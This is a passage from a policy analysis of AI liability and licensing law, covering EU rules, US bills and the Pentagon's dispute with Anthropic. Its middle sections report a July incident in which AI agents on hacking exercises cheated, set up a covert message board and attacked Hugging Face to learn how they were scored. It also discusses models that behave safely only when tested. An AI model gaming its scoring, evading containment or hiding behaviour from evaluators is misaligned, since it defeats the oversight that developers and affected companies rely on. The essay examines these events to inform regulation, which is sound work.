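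The directive also deals with part of the misuse problem. If a hacker exploits a defect in a product, the hacker's involvement does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. But a general-purpose model, like a telephone, is not necessarily defective just because someone uses it to commit fraud.

A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may narrow this defence. AI developers may find it hard to use because they know that their models sometimes misbehave, even if they can't predict every failure.

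Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot cannot claim. It also excludes property and data used only for work.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence under national rules. It would have given them better access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked the way Hugging Face was could not use the Product Liability Directive, because it is not an individual and the agents came from an experiment, not a product on the market. It would have to prove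 negligence under national law without the help the proposal offered, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers.

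## Can licensing deal with both misuse and loss of control?

Licensing suits harms that are too large to pay for or impossible to reverse, because it requires a developer to get permission before going ahead, whereas liability lets the developer go ahead and pay later. One agency could handle both misuse and loss of control, but it would probably have to require more than one kind of permission, because the two harms can happen at different times.

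### How a licence works

No US statute requires a licence to build or release an AI model. A full scheme would have six parts:

1. A coverage threshold decides who has to apply. Most proposals use the computing power that went into training, often 10²⁶ operations, because a developer can calculate it in advance.
2. The developer submits evidence, such as test results, a security plan and a description of its safeguards. Examiners may also test the model themselves.
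3. The agency makes a decision by comparing the evidence with a legal test.
4. It attaches conditions, for instance that only certain customers may use the model's most dangerous abilities.
5. It monitors the developer through inspections and incident reports.
6. It can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks a condition or new evidence shows that the model is more dangerous than it seemed.

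Whether a model gets a license can depend on the legal test. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass a test that only requires benefits to exceed risks, but fail one that caps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on the most powerful models, has outside auditors apply the first kind of test.

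The burden of proof also matters. If the evidence leaves an even chance that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer that has to show the model is safe will fail, and the model won't be released. If officials instead have to show that it is dangerous, they will probably fail too, and the release will go ahead. Only the first arrangement is really a licence, and most of the bills now in Congress are closer to the second.

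### Permission to train, to use and to release

A law can require permission at three points in a model's life.

| Permission needed before | What the agency can examine | Misuse it could prevent | Loss of control it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, security and results from earlier models | Thieves stealing the model | Training runs that the developer can't contain |
| Internal use | The model and the systems it runs on | Misuse by staff or intruders | Escapes during testing and research |
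| Release | The model, its safeguards and its intended users | Misuse by customers and the public | Accidents with customers' agents |

An agency that rules on a training run must judge a model before it exists, mostly from how its predecessors behaved, so a cautious agency will stop some harmless models. If the agency waits until release, it can test the finished model, but the developer may have been running it for months by then.

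Permission for internal use falls in between, and it is the hardest to design. A developer may launch thousands of agents for a single experiment, and no agency could approve each one. A regulator would instead have to license the way a company runs its experiments, much as governments approve laboratories to handle dangerous germs. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes this approach, proposing hazard levels for AI modelled on the US system for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each would have its own safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

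### Misuse depends on who gets access

A model that can find security holes is useful both to a hospital's security team and to a gang that wants to hold the hospital to ransom. A rule against misuse therefore has to distinguish between users or between requests.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is for the general public and has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and security teams and life scientists apply through separate programmes. Anthropic first used this arrangement in June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explained that releasing such a capable model without safeguards would carry risks in areas such as cybersecurity.

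The two forms would need different licences even though they have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For the public form, the agency would ask how easily people can get around the safeguards. For the restricted form, it would ask how well the company checks applicants and whether a criminal could steal or rent an approved account.

Tiered access seems to have little downside for ordinary users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. This is only one test, chosen by the company, and a biologist who works on viruses would run into the safeguards far more often than the average scientist.

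Anthropic does this voluntarily, but a voluntary scheme binds only the company that adopts it, and only for as long as the company chooses. Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse, which is the sort of monitoring condition a licence would contain. For now, some security customers who already had an exemption can keep it. There may be good commercial or privacy reasons for that, but under a licence an official would have to accept them.

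### Open weights

All of this depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't vet the people who run the model or see what they do, and they can often remove the safeguards with a little extra training.

Publishing a model's weights also makes withdrawal impossible. Suppose criminals find a way to misuse a model and do $10 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and takes three months to notice and stop them, the damage is $30 million. If it has published the weights and the model stays useful to criminals for five years, the damage is $600 million. Monitoring and withdrawal, the last two parts of a licensing scheme, can't stop the misuse once the weights are published, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time.

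A licensing agency need not ban the publication of all model weights. Open models let outside researchers study how AI works, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and give customers an alternative to a handful of large companies. For most models, these benefits come with little extra danger. An agency could set a higher bar for publishing weights than for hosting the same model, or make the developer wait until defenders have had time to fix the security holes the model can find.

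Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights counts as a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model but would not need anyone's permission. An American licence also would not stop people from downloading weights published by a company in another country.

### Loss of control can come before release

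METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another group work on its premises for six days.

METR found that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some exercises were mistakenly impossible to solve, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the exercises. METR warns that its evidence is incomplete and that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

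A licence for release would have missed this, partly because one of the models involved was internal. A developer doesn't apply to release a model it doesn't plan to sell, so the agency would not have examined it.

The safeguards also differed. OpenAI (2026) reports that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, an examiner who tested the commercial product could have correctly found it quite safe, because the danger came from what the company did with its models before adding the guardrails.

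A licence for release could have led to a similar attack, because the agency would want to know whether a model can hack, and testing that means giving the model hacking exercises. OpenAI was collecting the same evidence that a licence application would include. A law that requires dangerous tests should therefore also say how to contain them, and that rule has to apply before the first test.

OpenAI also had a chance to act earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

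A licence for internal use could have changed that decision. It might require a developer to pause an experiment when agents get around a barrier, and to resume only after someone outside the team has investigated. The staff on call would then have had to pause, which would have been a minor disruption compared with what followed. This condition works only if the developer notices the breach, as OpenAI did in June but not during the attack.

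Writing such rules for one company would be a mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The split between the two harms is not exact. Someone who steals a model's weights can misuse it even if the developer has not released it, so security rules have to start when training does. An agent can also escape a customer's control after the developer has released it.

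### What Congress has proposed

The US government has already acted once as if it had a licensing power. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. He calls this a "de facto licensing regime" built on powers that nobody designed for AI, with no due process for the company. The government later lifted the controls.

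Bills in Congress would give officials clearer powers, though only one of those below would make developers get approval first.

| Proposal | Harm | Stage | Approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Both | Before release | Yes |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Mainly misuse for weapons | Design and release | No, but the government could block a release |
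| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Both | Development, internal use and release | Only for auditors |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Any catastrophic harm | Once a danger appears | No |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Both | Before wide use, and in emergencies | None announced |

The bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest to a licence. It would keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that these would cover weaponisation by foreign adversaries, loss of control and "scheming behavior". The bill therefore deals with both misuse and loss of control, but it applies when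 a system goes to market, so it would not have stopped the July attack. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft, which the negotiators had not published. AI developers would owe a duty of care and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

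Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which mostly means misuse. The duty of care could also help with loss of control, depending on how the senators word it. If it covers only product design, a company could argue that an experiment is not a product. If it covers development in general, courts could apply it to how OpenAI ran its tests.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both misuse and loss of control. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the bill, which the House referred to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The definition applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,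 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The duties grow with the size of the developer. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
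| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a licensed auditor judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that the yearly audit of a large developer checks only whether the company follows its own framework. Only very large developers have to show an outsider that their safety practices are adequate.

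The developer still decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally, but its framework has to explain how it makes those decisions. If a model presents an *imminent* catastrophic risk, the government can order the company to suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary of Commerce has to justify the order at a hearing.

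This emergency power applies at the right stage for loss of control, but it might well be too slow. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, and by California's account the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. The attack also probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary might have had no grounds for an order even after an immediate referral. OpenAI would have had to report the incident, because the bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, although it does not define the phrase.

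Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add containment language because of the Hugging Face incident. The July text lacks a containment rule, which would apply to every experiment and not only to emergencies.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A working off switch is useful against loss of control at any stage, but it doesn't help against an attack that the developer hasn't noticed or a model whose weights are already on other people's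 computers.

The newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still only an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Representative Celeste Maloy said that companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders should check the work. Jacobs complained about models that break out of test environments, so the sponsors have loss of control in mind. They have not yet written the text that will determine whether the checks apply to those test environments.

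In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined it provision by provision. Rules that a market leader helps write might keep out its competitors. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024), which assessed several popular proposals for AI law, made this objection to licensing.

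If a license application costs $20 million, it would consume 0.2% of a developer's budget of $10 billion, but 10% of a budget of $200 million. Delay can hurt a small company even more, since it may have only one product to sell.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its tiers. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A lab that had spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would not count even as a large developer under the bill, because it would lack the required $50 million in revenue, so it would have no duty to publish a safety framework or undergo an audit. Loss of control would be the main worry at such a lab, because it does all its work internally. A threshold based on spending and computing power alone would cover it and still leave out the start-ups that licensing might crush.

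### Thresholds get old

Computing power is a convenient threshold, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Suppose the computing power needed for an ability halves every year, and a dangerous ability first appears in 2026 in a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train. By 2028 a developer could match it with 10²⁶ operations, and by 2029 with half that, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models keep getting bigger, so the law may cover more harmless ones.

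An agency therefore needs to be able to move the threshold in both directions. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review it at least every two years and take account of gains in efficiency, but they could only increase it. Raising the threshold would spare harmless large models from paperwork, but officials could not lower it to cover a dangerous small model.

A better approach would be to use computing power as a first filter. Any developer using more than a fairly low amount would run a short set of tests, and only models that showed dangerous abilities would need a full licence. This depends on the tests reliably detecting those abilities.

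### How good are the tests?

An agency can learn a lot from tests that are far from perfect. Suppose 1,000 models apply for a licence and 50 of them are dangerous. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones, so the agency rejects 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. Of the 865 models it approves, 10 (1.2%) are dangerous, compared with 5% of all applicants.

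That is a large improvement, though it costs the makers of 95 safe models a lot of money. The calculation is fairly realistic for misuse, because a model either can or can't explain how to make a pathogen, and skilled testers who push hard will usually find out.

Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. If half of the dangerous models that the tests would otherwise catch behave safely during testing, the agency catches only 20 of the 50. The other 30 make up 3.4% of the models it approves, and they would tend to be the most capable and deceptive ones. This is a reason to make licences for internal use depend more on barriers, monitoring and off switches, which an inspector can check however the model behaves.

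*An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) compares the regulation of AI with that of medicines. It uses "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must run certain experiments and gets its licence partly on the results, as happens with drugs. The paper identifies several ways in which frontier AI fits such a system badly. The product is hard to define, since developers and customers keep changing a model after its release. Some of the possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to put probabilities on them. The risks can spread to people who never used the product, while a drug mostly endangers the patient. Several companies may also contribute to one system.

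These are good reasons not to copy the drug system in detail. But Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of the problems.

The comparison with drug regulation is also useful for loss of control, because American drug companies need permission for more than sales. Before a company gives a new drug to its first human volunteer, it must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. That is close to a licence for internal use. A proposal for an "FDA for AI" that includes only a check before release leaves out this earlier control.

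### Regulators without expertise

Guha and colleagues also doubted that government had the technical capacity to run schemes like these. An agency that can't judge an application must either approve whatever the company sends, which gives the public false confidence, or refuse whatever it doesn't understand.

One answer is to hire private auditors. Bullock warns that if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by licensing the auditors. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a strong reason to record the problems they find.

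Bullock found another weakness in an earlier draft of the same legislation, the Great American AI Act. The draft required a developer to hire an auditor and open its records, but did not clearly require it to act on the auditor's findings. The later bill partly fixes this, because the most alarming findings go to an official who can stop the model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that public officials have to check AI first, because no independent private market for this exists yet. They could then gradually hand the work over to private firms they have approved. This order seems safer for loss of control, because a good examiner needs to see a company's unreleased models and security arrangements. It is slower, because the government has to find the experts.

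Bullock's best argument for licensing is that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, officials will intervene whether or not they are competent to, and they can't build up expertise in days. The June order against Fable 5 was such an intervention, made without a prepared agency. A modest system of reports and audits would at least train the people who might later have to run a strict one. A licensing agency could begin with duties it can perform well, such as inspecting test environments, and take on release decisions as its tests improve.

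### Licences with unrelated conditions

A licence is powerful because a company can't do business without it, which tempts governments to attach conditions unrelated to the danger.

China has gone furthest in this direction. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is formally only registration, in practice officials test the service first and can hold it back, so it works much like a licence for release.

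In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document listing 31 risks that a service should be tested for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. Others include discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics and violations of privacy. The company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample have to be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of ones it shouldn't answer. It should also answer nearly all the questions on another list, which includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass just by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

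This system is well designed for controlling what chatbots tell the public, with a clear threshold, numerical tests and a regulator that can refuse approval. It is much weaker protection against a catastrophe, because a model could answer every political question correctly and still help a skilled hacker. The interim rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have covered an experiment like OpenAI's.

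Extra conditions also make licensing decisions worse. Suppose each condition wrongly fails 5% of acceptable models, and the errors are unrelated. Then about 90% of acceptable models get a licence if there are two conditions, but only about 60% do if there are ten. The agency will come under pressure to relax its conditions, and it may well relax the ones that matter most for safety, because those are often the most expensive to meet. When it refuses a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was dangerous or was unwanted for some other reason.

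Democracies face the same temptation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met certain principles of political neutrality. That order covers only the government's own purchases, but an American licensing agency with vague criteria would give a president similar influence over every model on the market. Another president could just as easily delay a licence until the company promised to protect call-centre jobs.

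Congress could make this harder by writing a short list of dangers into the law and requiring the agency to give its reasons. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a fair model. Each order has to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary has to lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, and the developer can go to court.

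## When is it reasonable to use an existing law for a new AI harm?

Until Congress passes one of these bills, American officials who want to act against an AI harm have to use powers that lawmakers granted for other purposes. They have already tried export controls, state unfair competition law and statutes about sabotage of government computer systems, and some of these attempts are more defensible than others.

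### The case for stretching

Old laws often fit new machines. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court heard the case of a car owner who was injured when a wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and a manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its direct customers. Courts made an exception for dangerous things such as poison, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo extended it to any product that would be dangerous if its maker was careless. No legislature had to pass a car liability act, and courts in other states gradually followed.

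An existing law also comes with judges who know it, staff who enforce it and penalties that already apply. California could sue OpenAI only four months after the break-in at Hugging Face because the state already had nuisance and unfair competition laws.

In this invented example, an AI harm costs $10 million a month, and a purpose-built law would take two years to pass and then prevent 90% of it. Meanwhile, officials could stretch an old law that prevents half of the harm, with a 40% chance that a court stops them after a year. Over the two years, the harm would cost $240 million if they wait and an average of $144 million if they stretch the old law, a saving of $96 million. That saving disappears if legislators treat the problem as solved and pass the new law at least 16 months later than they otherwise would.

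*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) makes the classic argument against writing a separate law for each technology. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, noted that courts hear many cases about people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them. He argued that a course collecting these cases would be shallow, because it would miss the principles they share with other cases. Someone who wants to know who pays for a horse's kick, he said, should study torts. Similarly, he thought lawyers should develop sound rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

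He also doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to write special rules for them, and he expected his own knowledge to be out of date within five years. The same concern applies to AI. A statute written for the chatbots of early 2023 might not have covered agents that work for days without supervision.

Easterbrook thought existing law was flawed. Courts still had not settled when a researcher may photocopy an article, and the Supreme Court had split 4–4 on a photocopying case. He wanted clearer property rights, and some new ones in internet domain names, so that people could bargain. Since lawmakers would often give a right to the wrong person, he advised them to choose arrangements that private deals could easily reverse.

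Bargaining suits AI disputes much better when the parties can anticipate them. A publisher and a developer can agree on a price before the developer trains a model on the publisher's books, but Hugging Face could not have negotiated with OpenAI over an attack that neither of them expected.

### What old laws take for granted

Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that internet law could teach lawyers something general. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", which means the physical world or, online, the software and hardware. A legal rule often depends on the other three. For example, a ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop, where the seller can see that a customer is a child, but much less well online, where the seller can't. Lawmakers then have to decide whether to change the rule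 or make someone change the software.

US computer crime law has a similar weakness when the intruder is an AI agent. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a prosecutor might not find anyone with the necessary intent. Congress could drop the intent requirement, or it could require developers to contain their agents, which in Lessig's terms would regulate the architecture.

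In the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig said he was making a claim about cyberspace, not defending a special law for every subject, so his disagreement with Easterbrook is narrower than it seems. General principles can still govern a new technology, as Easterbrook wanted, but someone has to check whether the facts behind them have changed.

Lawmakers who write a new statute can also bring in old assumptions by borrowing methods from other fields. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), law professor Margot Kaminski calls these assumptions "policy baggage". Her subject is risk regulation, in which an agency, such as an environmental regulator, tries to reduce risks across society instead of compensating individual victims. She sees why lawmakers borrowed this method for AI, whose harms, like pollution, can be widespread, hard to trace and partly in the future.

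But risk regulation usually assumes that society will use the technology and only needs to make it safer. It also gives priority to harms that officials can measure. An agency that assesses a facial recognition system is likely to reduce its error rate and neglect the effect of constant public surveillance, which is much harder to measure. Regulators can also struggle to admit what they don't know. Kaminski describes nuclear regulators who treated the chance of buried waste escaping as zero, although they knew they couldn't be sure. The rock turned out to have fractures that let water through, and water can carry plutonium.

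This is a serious warning about loss of control, where reliable numbers are scarce. Kaminski proposes borrowing from a wider range of legal tools. She thinks the new AI laws rely too much on impact assessments, in which a company documents its own risks, and neglect licensing, monitoring after release and tort law. Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a regulator missed.

Even recent AI rules can fit newer AI badly. Wang and colleagues show that many of these rules are designed around systems with one task, such as predicting which borrowers will default. The developer can hold back some past loans, test the system's predictions against what happened to them, and count the mistakes. Another tester with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers give it sets of questions about reasoning or bias. A good score on these may reveal little about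 how well the model will do a particular job.

Wang and colleagues give a New Mexico bill, HB 60, as an example of a bad fit. The bill covers systems that generate content but would require developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list factors such as income and repayment history, but it is hard to see what a chatbot developer would list for a paragraph about the French Revolution.

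### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was a new statute, but its drafters modelled it on the EU's product-safety laws, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer has to show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. Some products need approval from an independent body, and national authorities can order dangerous products off the market.

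The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, banned a few uses of AI and put most of its requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. Kaminski noticed that, because of its borrowed design, the draft regulated threats to people's rights less strictly than threats to their safety. An AI system that was part of a product already needing an independent safety check went through the same check, but a company could usually certify its own system if the main danger was to fundamental rights.

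ChatGPT came out while lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open models are exempt from parts of this. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble lists both misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control among these risks.

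These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's product-safety design causes the most trouble when harm happens before there is a product. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month,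 so the dispute may soon have practical consequences.

The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an attack on another company's servers happened in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, since the developer intended to keep the agents inside.

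The Commission has a better argument when an experiment uses a model that is already on sale, because the exemption covers only work before release. The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A company could reply that this duty starts only once the model is on the market, and that reply looks strong for a model it has never released. Other EU laws still apply to exempt research, but they don't give the Commission these powers over the model.

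The borrowed design works reasonably well for released models, but for internal experiments a clear amendment would be better than a strained reading of "real world conditions". Lawmakers could keep the exemption for ordinary research, which it exists to protect, and add a containment duty for tests of dangerous abilities.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US Department of Defense stretched a law much further in its dispute with Anthropic. In late 2025, it asked Anthropic to accept a contract term that allowed "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk".

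Two statutes allow such a designation. Congress created the older one, section 3252, out of concern in 2010 that the global trade in computer equipment exposed the military to attacks on its networks. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses similar wording but refers to "any person". According to Lawfare, the only known earlier public use of either law was against a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and the government was not known to have designated any American company.

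The Pentagon used both statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). It lost on the 2018 law and won on the older one.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer says the armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around a model that might refuse an order.

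At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer also argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for less intrusive measures first.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected Anthropic's designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin read the statute as covering hidden acts such as hacking, and she saw no sign that Anthropic, which was arguing openly about a contract, was planning sabotage. She found that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining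 reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised it in public. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the safeguards in the law. Congress required officials to explain which less intrusive measures they had considered, and they didn't. The Pentagon's own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

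A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a national security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic had also disputed the use of Claude in a military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions.

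The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary", but they can't easily both be right about the motive. They also saw the refusals differently. Lin noted that staff in one episode, at a health agency, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to how training shapes what any version of the model will do.

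Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words described different threats. The criticism is reasonable, though judges disagree about how much a law's history should count when its text is broad. The Pentagon clearly had a purchasing problem, but it is much less clear that a law about tampering was the right way to solve it.

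On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists the case as ongoing in November.

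### The Defense Production Act order

Three days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened that the Pentagon might invoke another law, the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions if it did not give way. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to make sure that industry could supply the country's defence. As Lin observed, using it would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

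President Biden had used the same act for a very different purpose. His executive order of October 2023 relied on it to make companies report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

The order relied on the act's power to collect information about the industries that defence depends on. Officials had long used that power to survey manufacturers, so asking who could build powerful models, and where, was a modest extension. The Commerce Department argued that the reports should also include safety results, because the armed forces would need reliable models. Critics replied that the order used an emergency production law to supervise a civilian industry.

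The reports could have alerted officials to a dangerous model, but the order gave them no power to stop a company from training or releasing it. The act's maximum penalty for wilfully failing to report is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

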